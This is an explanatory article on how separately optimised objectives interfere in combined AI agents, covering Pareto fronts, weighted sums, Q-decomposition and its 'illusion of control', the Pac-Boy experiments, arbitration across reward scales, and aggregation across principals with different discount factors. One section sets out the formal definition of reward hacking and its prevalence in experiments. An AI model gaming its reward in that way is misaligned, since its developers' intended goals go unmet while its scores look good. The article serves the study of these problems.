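# Interference between separately optimised objectives in combined AI agents

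## Objectives, trade-offs and interference

An AI agent is a system that chooses actions or produces outputs to do well at some task. Developers seldom tune one for a single goal. They train a language model for correct answers and then for user approval, join subsystems that different teams built, or set several agents to work on the same job. Interference occurs when the system does worse at one of these goals than it would have done if the developers had pursued that goal alone. Part of this loss may be unavoidable because the goals conflict. The rest comes from how the developers combined the goals, and a better method would avoid it.

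Suppose one team at a software company tunes a support assistant to fix customers' problems, and another tunes it to keep conversations short, since long ones cost money and frustrate customers. A customer reports a crash that happens about once a week. Finding the cause would take a dozen questions, while the shortest conversation would be a stock reply telling the customer to restart. An assistant trained towards both goals might ask a few generic questions and then guess, which takes far longer than the stock reply and seldom fixes the problem.

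### The terms

An *objective* is a quantity that developers train or select a system to increase, here the share of problems fixed and the brevity of conversations. A *reward* is the number a training process gives an action or output to grade it on an objective. A *policy* is the rule an agent uses to choose its actions or outputs. It is deterministic if it always gives the same choice in the same situation, and stochastic if the choice is drawn at random with set probabilities. A *combined agent* is a system built from several objectives, subagents, models or agents that developers tuned at least partly separately.

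With two objectives, every policy has a pair of scores, and these pairs have no single order from worst to best. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) gives the usual partial ordering, in which one policy Pareto-dominates another when it scores at least as high on every objective and strictly higher on at least one. A policy is *Pareto-optimal* when no available policy dominates it, so any policy that scores higher on one objective scores lower on another. The scores of the Pareto-optimal policies make up the *Pareto front*.

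To choose a point on the front, developers must also decide how much each objective matters. They mostly do this by *scalarisation*, which turns several rewards into one number, usually a weighted sum. This is convenient because a weighted sum is itself an ordinary reward that adds up over time, so standard training methods work on it unchanged. But the weights are harder to interpret than they look because rewards differ in scale and calibration, as Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*. Multiplying a reward by ten has the same effect as multiplying its weight by ten.

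### A compromise that no weighted sum selects

Suppose the support assistant has three policies to choose from, scored between 0 and 1 on each objective.

| Policy | Problems fixed | Brevity |
|---|---|---|
| Full diagnosis | 1 | 0 |
| Stock reply | 0 | 1 |
| One well-chosen question, then the likeliest fix | 0.45 | 0.45 |

The one-question policy is Pareto-optimal. Full diagnosis fixes more problems but scores nothing on brevity, and the stock reply is shorter but fixes nothing.

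If problems fixed has a weight of w and brevity has a weight of 1 − w, full diagnosis scores w, the stock reply scores 1 − w, and the one-question policy scores 0.45w + 0.45(1 − w), which is 0.45 for every w. Because the weights sum to 1, at least one of them is 0.5 or more, so one of the two extreme policies always outscores the one-question policy. Even equal weights, which might seem to favour balance, give the two extremes 0.5 each and the one-question policy 0.45.

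On a graph, the straight line between the two extremes passes through (0.5, 0.5), and the compromise sits just below it, in a dent that makes the front non-convex. Maximising a weighted sum means sliding a straight line outwards until it last touches a policy. The line can last touch a corner or a flat edge, but never a point in a dent. *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2020) treats the failure of weighted sums on non-convex fronts as well known. A developer who sees only extreme behaviour from a weighted sum therefore cannot rule out that a compromise exists. Retuning the weights will not find the compromise here, because the best policy jumps from the stock reply to full diagnosis as w passes 0.5.

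People sometimes want policies that no weighted sum of their objectives would select. Roijers and colleagues describe a mine owner who can send equipment to a site with one mineral, a site with another, or a poorer site with both. The owner might pick the mixed site to keep clients with different interests happy. If that site lies in a dent in the trade-off curve, no pair of prices per kilo would make it the best choice, so the owner is using a nonlinear rule, knowingly or not.

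### When random mixing closes the gap

The company could also toss a fair coin for each customer to choose between full diagnosis and the stock reply. On average this scores (0.5, 0.5), which beats the one-question policy on both objectives. Roijers and colleagues show that, in general, mixtures of the policies found by weighted sums can match or dominate every other policy, including any that lie in a dent. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) likewise shows that once stochastic policies are allowed, the achievable scores form a convex polytope, a flat-sided shape without dents, and every Pareto-optimal policy maximises some weighted sum.

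At equal weights, however, the two extremes and all their mixtures tie at 0.5, so the sum gives no reason to prefer the even mixture. A weighted sum always has a maximum at a corner of the shape, as *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) notes, and a training run may stop at a corner.

An agent can also close the gap without randomness. Roijers and colleagues adapt an example from White (1982) in which three actions give rewards of (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1) each time they are taken. Among policies that always repeat one action, repeating the (1, 1) action is Pareto-optimal. But alternating between the other two actions does better on both objectives when the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step it lies in the future, is above 0.5. At a discount factor of 0.9, repeating the (1, 1)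 action gives a total of 10 on each objective, while alternating gives about 15.8 on one and 14.2 on the other.

Whether such mixing is useful depends on whether the company cares about average results or each customer's result. Suppose it judges by the worse of the two scores. If it first averages each score over thousands of customers, the coin toss gets 0.5 and the one-question policy gets 0.45. If it judges each conversation separately, the coin toss gets 0 every time, since every customer receives one extreme or the other, while the one-question policy still gets 0.45 (if it performs evenly). *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) calls these two criteria scalarised expected returns and expected scalarised returns, and observes that they are equivalent when the scores are combined as a weighted sum but can differ when they are combined nonlinearly.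 Its examples are cases where a good average does little to make up for a bad individual outcome: patients who would object to a random choice of medicine, and a dam policy with some chance of flooding the town below.

Judging policies by the worse of their two scores, instead of by a weighted sum, selects the one-question policy from the table. But training on this rule from the start is a problem for most training methods, because they rely on scores adding up step by step, and under this rule they don't. The best action in the same situation can then depend on what the agent has already collected. In an example from Roijers and colleagues, an agent must choose between a reward of (4, 4) and one of (0, 5). If it has already collected (3, 3), it should take (4, 4), which makes its lower total 7 instead of 3. If it has collected (5, 0), it should take (0, 5), which makes its lower total 5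 instead of 4.

### Avoidable losses

A fourth policy in the assistant's table could ask a few generic questions and then guess, with a score of (0.3, 0.3). The one-question policy would score higher on both objectives, so nobody who cares about either one would have a reason to use the fourth.

A *trade-off* is a loss on one objective that no available policy could avoid, given what is gained on another. *Interference* is the whole loss on an objective when it is combined with others, compared with optimising it alone. Problems fixed reaches 1 when optimised alone but 0.3 under the guessing policy, so the interference is 0.7. Of the four policies, those with brevity at 0.3 or better reach at most 0.45 on problems fixed, so 0.55 of the loss is a trade-off and the other 0.15 is avoidable.

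If the company can assign customers at random, however, it can run full diagnosis for 70% of them and give the rest the stock reply, which scores (0.7, 0.3). Only 0.3 of the loss is then a trade-off, and 0.4 is avoidable. How the loss divides therefore depends on which policies count as available, and nobody can list all the policies available to a large language model. In practice, researchers show that a loss was avoidable by producing a policy that does better on one objective and no worse on the others. Failing to find such a policy is much weaker evidence that the loss was a trade-off.

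Papers define "interference" differently. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, count an objective as suffering interference when it falls from its own peak during training, by more than a noise floor and 15% of its range, while another objective improves. This is easy to measure from one run, but it misses an objective that never rises, which a comparison with separate training would catch.

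### How common is conflict in principle?

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) prove that for almost every pair of objectives, raising one can lower the other. They study a proxy reward that stands in for the true one, but their definition treats the two rewards symmetrically, so it also covers two objectives of equal standing.

The setting is a Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. Each reward depends only on the current step. J₁(π) and J₂(π) are the expected discounted totals that policy π earns on the two rewards. The pair is *hackable* over a set of policies if switching from some policy π in the set to another, π′, raises one total and lowers the other, so that J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′). A reward is *trivial* if every policy earns the same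 total on it. Two rewards are *equivalent* if they rank all policies in the same order. The theorem is that any two non-trivial rewards that are not equivalent are hackable over the set of all stationary policies, which choose actions by the current state alone and may randomise. It needs no further assumption about how the environment behaves.

The proof is easiest to follow for agents that can also choose a policy at random at the start and stick to it. Suppose no two policies are ranked in opposite orders by the two rewards. Then some policy is best on both rewards and some policy is worst on both. Rescale each reward so that the worst policy scores 0 and the best scores 1. An agent that runs the best policy with probability λ and the worst otherwise scores λ on both. Let any other policy score α on the first reward and β on the second. If α is smaller than β, choose λ halfway between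 them. The mixture then beats that policy on the first reward and loses to it on the second, which contradicts the assumption. The same argument rules out α being larger than β. So α equals β for every policy, and the two rewards are equivalent. Stationary policies need a separate geometric argument, because randomising at each step differs from randomising once. For example, an agent in a hallway that picks left or right once reaches an end, while one that picks again at every step wanders.

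Narrowing the set of policies does not help much. The theorem holds for any set that contains an open region of policy space, such as all policies within a small margin of the best on a given reward, or all nearly deterministic ones. Skalse's summary on the AI Alignment Forum, *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking*, adds the example of policies sufficiently close to a given base policy. This example matters because fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, starts from a base policy. The theorem does not extend to finite sets of policies, including the set of all deterministic ones. In a finite set, every reward has some non-trivial, non-equivalent partner that never conflicts with it. Skalse expects this to be of little practical help, since the partner can be a slightly perturbed version of the same reward.

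The theorem concerns whether there is a pair of policies that the proxy and the true reward rank in opposite orders. It does not predict what training will do. In the paper's cleaning robot example, suppose the true reward is one point for each of three rooms cleaned and the proxy counts only the attic. Cleaning only the attic scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the other two rooms, but lower on the true reward, so this pair of rewards is hackable. Yet cleaning all three rooms maximises both rewards, so there is no trade-off at that point.

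The definition also doesn't depend on how large a conflict is or whether training would encounter it. Skalse and colleagues call the definition arguably too strict and write that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". They cite experiments by Pan and colleagues (2022), who built proxy rewards by hand for several environments and found reward hacking in five of nine settings. The proportion is little guide to ordinary training because those proxies were made to test for the problem, but even with them hacking didn't always occur. A guarantee against hacking can also hold if it covers few enough policies. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves one, under its own assumptions, for only two policies: a reference policy and the policy that is optimal for a learned reward.

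Whether objectives interfere depends on the path that training takes. Lu and Jiang argue that training on a weighted sum of objectives can raise one of them early and lower it later, even when the objectives do not conflict on the Pareto front. Researchers look for interference during training in several ways, including checking for gradient conflict, where the parameter changes that would raise one objective oppose those that would raise another.

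### Where objectives meet

The path also depends on when developers combine the objectives, though the effect varies by model and objective. Liang and colleagues trained a separate policy for each reward, plus one that captures failures of any kind, and combined the policies' word-by-word scores as the model wrote, instead of adding the rewards before each training update. On science questions, this beat the best reward-adding method by 17.8 points on a small DeepSeek model, but by only 0.6 on a larger Qwen model. Much of the larger gain came from more answers being in the required format. On the harder of the two question sets, the share of answers in the right format rose from 26% to 81%, while accuracy rose from 28% to 33%.

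Developers can combine objectives at these points:

- In the choice of an action. Subagents each rate the possible moves for their own objective and a central rule adds up the ratings, as in Q-decomposition and the game Pac-Boy. A machine that acts for several people with different time preferences or beliefs faces a similar choice, and Harsanyi's theorem, the classic argument for weighted sums, does not carry over to it unchanged.
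- In the training reward, as when a language model learns accuracy, clarity and conciseness together, or in OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025.
- In a sequence of training stages, where a later stage can undo an earlier one. Helpfulness and harmlessness in chat assistants meet in this way as well as in a shared reward.
- In the model's weights, when developers merge models that they trained separately.
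- In the choice of which model to release, when a benchmark score stands in for other qualities.
- Between separate agents, either teammates tuned on different task metrics or rivals trained to win the same buyers, voters and readers.

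## Subagents that vote on actions: Q-decomposition and Pac-Boy

Developers can give each objective its own learner and combine the learners only when the agent has to act. Russell and Zimdars (2003) proposed a simple design of this kind in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*. The agent consists of a central arbitrator and several subagents, each with its own reward and learning process. For every action the agent could take, each subagent gives the arbitrator an *action value*, or Q-value, which estimates the total discounted reward that will follow on that subagent's objective. The arbitrator adds up the values for each action and picks the action with the highest sum.

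Action values give an arbitrator more information than recommendations do. Suppose a delivery robot has one subagent for speed and one for battery life. The speed subagent rates a steep short cut at 10, a gentle slope at 8 and a long flat road at 0, while the battery subagent rates them at 0, 8 and 10. If each subagent recommended only its highest-rated route, the arbitrator would have to pick the short cut or the flat road. When the subagents report their values instead, the arbitrator adds them to get 10, 16 and 10, and picks the gentle slope.

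Splitting the agent can also make learning much easier, because each subagent can ignore whatever doesn't affect its objective. Simpkins and Isbell (2019), in *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning*, describe a simulated bunny that looks for food on a 5×5 grid while avoiding a wolf. The bunny, the food and the wolf can each be in 25 places, so a single learner faces 15,625 situations. A food subagent needs to track only the bunny and the food, and a wolf subagent only the bunny and the wolf, so each faces 625.

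### How waiting comes to look better than acting

The value of an action depends on what the agent does afterwards, so a subagent's learning method has to assume something about later actions. Q-learning, a standard method, assumes that the best available action will be taken at each later step. This is reasonable for an agent with one objective, because it will choose those actions itself. But a subagent learns which actions are best for its own objective, and the arbitrator may choose others. *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning* (Rietz, Schaffernicht and colleagues, 2023) credits Russell and Zimdars with naming this error the *illusion of control*.

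*Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which an agent can take one of two goals or wait. Taking either goal ends the task. If each goal is worth 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, subagent 1 values waiting at 0.9, because it assumes that the agent will take goal 1 on the next step. Subagent 2 makes the same assumption about goal 2.

| Action | Subagent 1 | Subagent 2 | Sum |
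|---|---|---|---|
| Take goal 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Take goal 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Wait | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 |

The arbitrator picks waiting. Nothing has changed at the next step, so it picks waiting again, and the agent never collects anything. The 1.8 includes two rewards that the agent could never collect together.

This resembles the puzzle of Buridan's ass, a donkey that starves because it can't choose between food and drink. Tossing a coin would save the donkey but would not help here, because waiting has a higher sum than either goal. This can happen even when the goals are not equally good. If goal 2 were worth 2, waiting would score 2.7 and goal 2 only 2. Waiting has the highest sum whenever the discount factor is larger than the better goal's share of the total reward, here two thirds.

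The general error is easy to see in symbols. Let Qⱼ(s, a) be subagent j's value for action a in situation s, rⱼ its immediate reward, s′ the next situation and γ the discount factor. Leaving out chance events, Q-learning moves each subagent towards

Qⱼ(s, a) = rⱼ + γ maxₐ′ Qⱼ(s′, a′).

Adding this up over the subagents gives the total reward plus γ times a sum of maxima, where each subagent may have picked a different next action. The agent can take only one next action, so the correct term is γ times the maximum of the sum. The sum of maxima is larger than this whenever no single action is best for every subagent, and equal to it otherwise, so the arbitrator overrates situations in which the subagents disagree.

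The same thing can happen when developers coordinate several agents by adding up their action values. *Decomposition Methods with Deep Corrections for Reinforcement Learning* (2018) uses the word "selfish" for the value estimates that come from solving each agent's problem alone.

### Learning from the arbitrator's choices

The repair is to replace the assumed next action with the one the arbitrator actually picks. A learning method called Sarsa does this. Its target is

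Qⱼ(s, a) = rⱼ + γ Qⱼ(s′, a*),

where a* is the arbitrator's choice in the next situation, and so the same for every subagent.

In the two-goal example, suppose the agent has been waiting. Both subagents learn that waiting leads only to more waiting, so the sum of their values for waiting falls towards 0, below the sum of 1 for each goal. Once the arbitrator settles on goal 1, subagent 1 values a single step of waiting at 0.9 and subagent 2 values it at 0. The sum for waiting is now 0.9, so the agent takes goal 1 at once. Subagent 2 gets no reward, which is a trade-off because the agent can take only one goal. The earlier loss from waiting forever was avoidable, because the agent could have taken either goal without reducing the other subagent's reward.

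The repair works in general because a* is defined as the action with the highest summed value, so the subagents' values for a* add up to the maximum of the sum. The total then satisfies the same equation as the action values of a single agent trained on the summed reward. Russell and Zimdars show that Sarsa subagents reach a globally optimal policy and that Q-learning subagents do not. This policy is optimal only for the summed reward, so the repaired agent can still miss a compromise that no weighted sum selects.

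The argument also requires all the subagents to share one discount factor, a condition that fails for a machine acting for people with different time preferences. Laroche and colleagues prove that learning from the arbitrator's choices reaches the optimal policy if every subagent sees the full situation. That condition can conflict with the main attraction of the design, which is that each subagent can work with only part of the situation. A subagent that sees only its own piece of fruit cannot predict where the agent will go for the other pieces, so it has to estimate the arbitrator's next choice from partial information. The proof then no longer applies, and learning may not converge. Q-learning subagents converge under milder conditions, but to the wrong values.

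### Traps in a maze

The waiting problem arises easily in navigation tasks. Laroche and colleagues imagine an agent with a wall to its south and a piece of fruit two steps away in each of the other three directions. Each piece is worth 1 and has its own subagent. Walking into the wall leaves the agent where it is.

If the agent walks into the wall, each piece is still two steps away. A subagent that assumes the agent will then head for its own piece values this at γ², so the sum is 3γ². If the agent steps north, the northern piece is one step away and worth γ, while the other two are three steps away and worth γ³ each. The sum is γ + 2γ³. At a discount factor of 0.9, walking into the wall scores 2.43 and stepping north scores 2.36, so the agent walks into the wall forever. At 0.4, the scores are 0.48 and 0.53, so it steps north towards the fruit. The two actions score the same at 0.5.

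Laroche and colleagues call a situation like this an *attractor*. In an attractor, every available action has a lower sum than the agent would assign to standing still for one step. The agent may stand still or wander among similar positions without ever reaching a goal.

They prove two sets of conditions that rule out attractors. One is that no action leaves any subagent worse off than losing a turn would. This could hold in a scheduling problem where each subagent handles one job and working on one job does not undo another. It fails in a maze, where a step towards one piece of fruit is often a step away from another. It also fails in the two-goal example, because taking goal 1 ends the task, so goal 2 can no longer be reached.

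The other set of conditions suits mazes better. Outcomes must be predictable, the agent must be able to undo each action with another, no reward may be negative, and the discount factor γ must be at most 1/(n − 1), where n is the number of actions. With four directions to move in, the limit is 1/3. This limit is exact for an agent with equally good fruit on all four sides, since 4γ² exceeds γ + 3γ³ once γ passes 1/3. But an agent gets stuck only if some action lets it stay in the trap, and in an open space it has no wall to walk into. Taking this into account raises the limit to 1/(n − 2), which is 0.5 for four actions, as in the three-fruit example.

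An agent that meets these conditions keeps making progress, but it may still take a poor route.

### Pac-Boy

Laroche and colleagues tested all this in Pac-Boy, a simplified Pac-Man. The maze is an 11×11 grid with 76 open positions. Pac-Boy always starts in the same position, and each of the other 75 has a 50% chance of holding a piece of fruit, so a game starts with 37.5 pieces on average. Two ghosts move at random. Eating a piece of fruit gives a reward of 1, and touching a ghost gives −10. The game ends when Pac-Boy has eaten all the fruit or after 300 steps.

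The positions of Pac-Boy, the fruit and the ghosts make about 10²⁸ possible situations, far too many for a table of action values. The researchers instead gave each possible fruit position its own subagent, which they call an advisor. A fruit advisor uses only Pac-Boy's position, so its table covers 76 situations, and it becomes inactive once Pac-Boy has eaten its piece. Each ghost also has an advisor, whose table covers the 5,776 combinations of Pac-Boy's position and the ghost's.

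The researchers compared three assumptions an advisor can make about Pac-Boy's later moves. An *egocentric* advisor assumes they will be the best moves for its own objective, as in Q-learning. An *agnostic* advisor assumes they will be random. An *empathic* advisor assumes they will be the moves the arbitrator chooses, as far as it can estimate them.

| Assumption about later moves | Discount factor | Result |
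|---|---|---|
| Egocentric | 0.4 | Near-optimal |
| Egocentric | 0.9 | Stays near the centre and leaves most of the fruit |
| Agnostic | 0.9 | Good, but rarely eats all the fruit |
| Empathic | 0.9 | Near-optimal |

With egocentric advisors and a discount factor of 0.9, Pac-Boy walked straight to the middle of the maze and stopped. It moved away when a ghost came close and avoided the ghosts perfectly, but it barely outscored a simple baseline, a single Q-learner that used a weighted sum of the same inputs. Empathic advisors with the same rewards and discount factor collected nearly everything, so almost all of the lost score was avoidable.

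Agnostic advisors can't produce attractors, because averaging over random moves gives the same answer before or after adding up the advisors. But a random walk near a ghost often runs into it, so these advisors overestimate the danger and keep Pac-Boy away from fruit near the ghosts. Laroche and colleagues note that van Seijen and others had still used this method earlier to beat Ms. Pac-Man, one of the hardest Atari games, with hundreds of subtasks.

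The egocentric method, though flawed, did surprisingly well at a discount factor of 0.4. It learned slightly faster than the empathic method and tended to finish the game about 20 turns sooner. At 0.4, a piece of fruit ten moves away adds less than 0.0003 to the sum, compared with 0.39 at 0.9. Pac-Boy therefore heads for the nearest fruit, which is close to the best plan in a maze where half the positions start with some. The assumption that the ghost advisor will control the next moves also does little harm near a ghost, because that advisor's values outweigh all the others there and the arbitrator mostly follows it.

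The low discount factor is a poor general fix because distant rewards almost vanish. The researchers showed this by adding random noise to each advisor's reward at every turn. With a discount factor of 0.4, a piece of fruit six moves away is worth about 0.01, which is the standard deviation of the weaker noise they tried. With 0.9, it is worth about 0.59. Empathic advisors, even with noise of 100 times the variance, outscored egocentric ones. A sparser maze would presumably expose the same weakness without any noise.

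### When the subagents use different scales

Learning from the arbitrator's choices makes the agent optimal for the sum of its subagents' rewards, which is useful only if those rewards can be meaningfully added. Suppose a programmer has written a food subagent for the bunny and then borrows a wolf subagent from a colleague who used much larger rewards. The bunny will avoid the wolf and almost ignore food, even though neither programmer made a mistake in their own subagent. Simpkins and Isbell point out that earlier work mostly avoided this problem because one team wrote all the subagents and chose compatible rewards.

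Bhat, Isbell and Mateas (2006), in *On the Difficulty of Modular Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Partial Programming*, argue that no arbitrator can solve it completely. As Simpkins and Isbell summarise the argument, a good arbitrator should have five properties:

- It can handle any set of subagents.
- If every subagent prefers the same action, it picks that action.
- Its choice between two actions does not depend on whether a third is available.
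- Multiplying one subagent's values by a constant does not change its choice.
- No single subagent always gets its way.

With three or more possible actions, no arbitrator has all five. This follows from Arrow's theorem about voting, a result in social choice theory, which studies how groups can combine their members' preferences. Without a common scale, the arbitrator can't tell whether a gap of 5 between two of one subagent's values matters more than a gap of 1 between two of another's. It can use little except each subagent's ranking of the actions, and the majority's preferences between actions can form a cycle. If three subagents rank the actions A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, two of them prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so whichever action the arbitrator picks, a majority prefers another.

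Every arbitrator therefore lacks at least one of the desired properties. If it adds up action values, multiplying one subagent's values by a constant can change which action it chooses. Programmers need that choice to stay the same if they want to reuse each other's subagents unchanged.

An alternative is to put every subagent's action values on a common scale before adding them. Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, tried this for an agent that is unsure which of several ethical theories is correct. Each theory acts as a subagent, weighted by how strongly the agent believes it. Their *variance voting* divides each theory's action values by their typical spread, so expressing a theory in larger numbers doesn't give it more influence. It also uses a Sarsa-like update to avoid the illusion of control.

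Dividing by the standard deviation lets an action that no theory favours change the outcome. Suppose a runaway trolley will hit ten people unless the agent diverts it towards one. A utilitarian theory rates diverting at −1 and doing nothing at −10. A theory that counts only the harm the agent itself causes rates them at −1 and 0. After the division, the gap between the two actions is 2 for both theories, so the theory with more weight wins. Then add a button that causes a disaster, which the utilitarian theory rates at −300 and the other at −10. Both theories rate it worst, but it raises the utilitarian standard deviation from 4.5 to about 139 and the other theory's from 0.5 to about 4.5. The utilitarian theory now needs about 77% of the weight to get the trolley diverted, up from just over half. This calculation uses the spread in a single situation, whereas Ecoffet and Lehman average it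 over many. In their experiments, adding the button also changed many choices from diverting to doing nothing.

Another method gave each theory an equal budget of votes to spend freely. The disaster button had no effect on this method. But in a single decision, each theory learned to spend its whole budget on the action it ranked highest, so the theory with more weight won, however little it had at stake. Budget voting almost never chose a third option that was second best for both theories, whereas variance voting chose it when the two theories had similar weights.

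Simpkins and Isbell's method, Arbi-Q, gives the decision to an arbitrator, which has its own reward and is a dictator in terms of the five properties. The arbitrator learns which subagent to put in charge in each situation, and the agent takes that subagent's highest-valued action instead of adding up all the subagents' values.

The researchers tested Arbi-Q on the bunny. The food subagent got 1 for finding food and −0.1 for each step without it, and the wolf subagent got −1 for meeting the wolf and 0.1 for each step it avoided the wolf. The researchers scored the bunny separately: 1 for a step in which it found food, 0 for meeting the wolf and 0.5 for any other step. When they multiplied the wolf subagent's rewards by 10, the Q-decomposition agent settled at a lower score. Arbi-Q scored about as well as Q-decomposition did when the subagents' reward scales matched, and its score didn't change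 when the wolf subagent's rewards were multiplied. It also worked equally well with Q-learning subagents, because it never adds up their overestimates.

The comparison somewhat favours Arbi-Q, because its arbitrator was trained on the score used to judge both methods, while the Q-decomposition agent was not. Someone also has to write the arbitrator's reward, and so decide how much danger a given amount of food is worth. The subagents' scales had been setting this trade-off by accident. Making it explicit is arguably an improvement, but the method offers no way to decide what it should be. Simpkins and Isbell acknowledge another limitation, that the agent always takes some subagent's favourite action. In the delivery robot example, this means Arbi-Q could never choose the gentle slope.

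If developers know which objective matters most, they can rank the objectives instead of scaling their rewards against each other. In the method of Rietz and colleagues, a lower-priority subagent may choose only among the actions that every higher-priority subagent rates within a set margin of its best. Scaling up the lower-priority subagent's rewards therefore gives it no influence over the higher-priority ones. But developers must still choose each margin in the units of the higher-priority subagent's rewards, and the method may give up a great deal on a lower-priority objective to prevent a small loss on a higher-priority one.

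### The case for keeping objectives apart

Despite these problems, separate subagents can learn faster than a single agent. Laroche and colleagues found one reason in an experiment on a 5×5 grid with five pieces of fruit. They trained neural networks to predict the value of a position, using 1,000 examples with exact answers. When the values are exact, an agent that acts on egocentric values does much worse than one that acts on the values for the whole task. With the trained networks, the egocentric values were the easiest to learn and this ranking reversed. The egocentric value of a position depends only on the distance to each piece of fruit, while the true value requires finding the best order in which to visit all the fruit. A crude target may therefore work better than a correct one that the network can't learn, though even in this experiment performance tended to drop sharply as the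 discount factor approached 1.

Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022) make a broader case in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, using a simulated animal that has to keep four bodily levels, such as water and sugar, near a target of 5. Each level starts at 0.5 and falls by 0.004 per step. The four resources are concentrated in different parts of a grid, so staying to top up one level lets the others run down. The animal sees only the 3×3 area around it and has one life of 30,000 steps in which to learn.

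The researchers compared one neural network, which learned from a combined reward for all four levels, with four smaller networks that each learned from one level. The two designs had the same total number of parameters, about 1.09 million. In the modular design, an arbitrator added up the four networks' action values. Both designs started with 100% random actions and reduced that share to 1% over a phase that the researchers varied from 1 to 10,000 steps.

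The single network did better with a longer phase of random exploration. The modular agent did equally well with any length, and with only one step, it matched or outperformed the best single networks. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that competition between the modular agent's networks makes it explore. When the water network prevails, the agent goes to places that the sugar network would not have chosen, and the sugar network learns from them.

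In a second test, the researchers fixed one of the four levels at 20 halfway through the run. The modular agent kept the other three near their targets, but with the single network they drifted and did not clearly recover. The abstract of a later paper, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt*, also reports that a modular design made agents much better at meeting their overall needs.

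The second test's result may be partly due to how the researchers combined the rewards. The single network's reward is the fall in an overall measure of need, the square root of the summed fourth powers of the four deviations from target. A level fixed at 20 deviates by 15, which alone puts this measure at 225. If one other level is off by 1 and the rest are on target, correcting it lowers the measure by only about 0.002, compared with 1 without the fixed level. So if the researchers kept the published formula after fixing the level, the single network received almost no reward for keeping the other three on target. Each network in the modular agent had its own reward, which the fixed level could not shrink. A plain sum of the four separate rewards would have avoided the problem without splitting the network.

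The modular agent in this study also used Q-learning, so its networks were subject to the illusion of control. The researchers chose a discount factor of 0.5 because the single network did best with it. This is also the limit below which Pac-Boy cannot get stuck, although the proof doesn't cover this task, where rewards are sometimes negative. They did not report the modular agent's performance at 0.9, where Pac-Boy with the same kind of subagents stopped in the middle of the maze.

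## One machine for principals with different time preferences or beliefs

The repair for voting subagents works only if they all share one discount factor. Developers can give the same discount factor to all the subagents they write, but a machine may also have to act for several people or organisations, its *principals*. Some principals care more than others about later rewards, and they may also disagree about what will happen.

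### Harsanyi's theorem

John Harsanyi published his theorem about weighted sums in 1955. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, restates it for machines that act over many steps. The options are the policies a machine could follow, including lotteries that pick a policy at random. The theorem has two premises:

- The principals and the machine all have preferences that satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. They rank the options without cycles. If they prefer A to B, they also prefer a lottery between A and C to the same lottery between B and C. And if they rank B between A and C, some lotteries between A and C are better than B and others are worse.
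- If every principal is indifferent between two options, so is the machine. This is called *Pareto indifference*.

Preferences that satisfy the first premise can be written as numbers, with a lottery worth the average of its possible results. If Vᵢ is the value of an option to principal i, the theorem's conclusion is that the machine values the option at

V = c + w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ + …

where c is a constant and the weights are the same in every situation and for every policy.

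The second premise implies that the machine's value can depend only on the principals' values. A coin toss between two options gives each principal the average of that principal's values for the two options, so it must also give the machine the average of its own two values. The function from the principals' values to the machine's value must therefore preserve averages, and only a weighted sum plus a constant does so in every case.

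The first premise rules out some reasonable ways to compromise. A machine that judges each option by how well the worse-off principal does can rate two options equally and still prefer a coin toss between them, which the axioms forbid. The second premise allows negative weights, so a machine could work against a principal who enjoys other people's suffering. All the weights are positive if the machine must also prefer any option that some principal likes more and none likes less.

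### Planning to work tomorrow

Pitis uses the example of an agent that chooses each day between work and play to show how fixed weights fail. A day of play gives a reward of 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, because the agent cares little about future play. A day of work gives a reward of 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. The two objectives have equal weights.

| Plan | Value for play | Value for work | Sum |
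|---|---|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Always work | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play for one day, then always work | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then always work | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow. But tomorrow the agent has the same choices, rewards and weights, so the best plan is again to play for one day and then work. The agent therefore plays every day, which is the plan it ranked lowest.

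Today, the agent values playing tomorrow at 0.25 and working tomorrow at 0.27, so it intends to work. When tomorrow comes, it values playing at 0.5 and working at 0.3, so it prefers to play.

Learning from the agent's actual choices doesn't fix this problem, unlike the similar-looking trap in which voting subagents keep an agent waiting forever. Even if the agent correctly predicts that it will play every day from tomorrow, working today would give it a total of 0.8 and playing today 1.00, so it still plays.

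Always playing is Pareto-optimal, since no other plan scores as high on the play objective. But the agent behaves as if work had no weight, even though its developers weighted the two objectives equally.

### The impossibility theorem

Pitis proves that the problem is general. The proof adds a condition called *dynamic consistency*, which requires the machine to rank plans for tomorrow in the same order today as it will tomorrow. It also adds two technical conditions: the method of combining preferences must work for any set of principals, including those with different discount factors, and each principal's preferences must be able to affect the result.

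The theorem shows that no machine can meet all these conditions and Harsanyi's two premises, even if each principal is rational and dynamically consistent. It assumes only that there are at least three policies, none a mixture of the other two.

The proof compares two ways of calculating the same number. It uses two plans for tomorrow that principal 1 values equally and principal 2 does not. Such a pair is easy to construct. If principal 1 prefers plan A to B and B to C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B for principal 1, but principal 2 will generally not be indifferent between that lottery and B.

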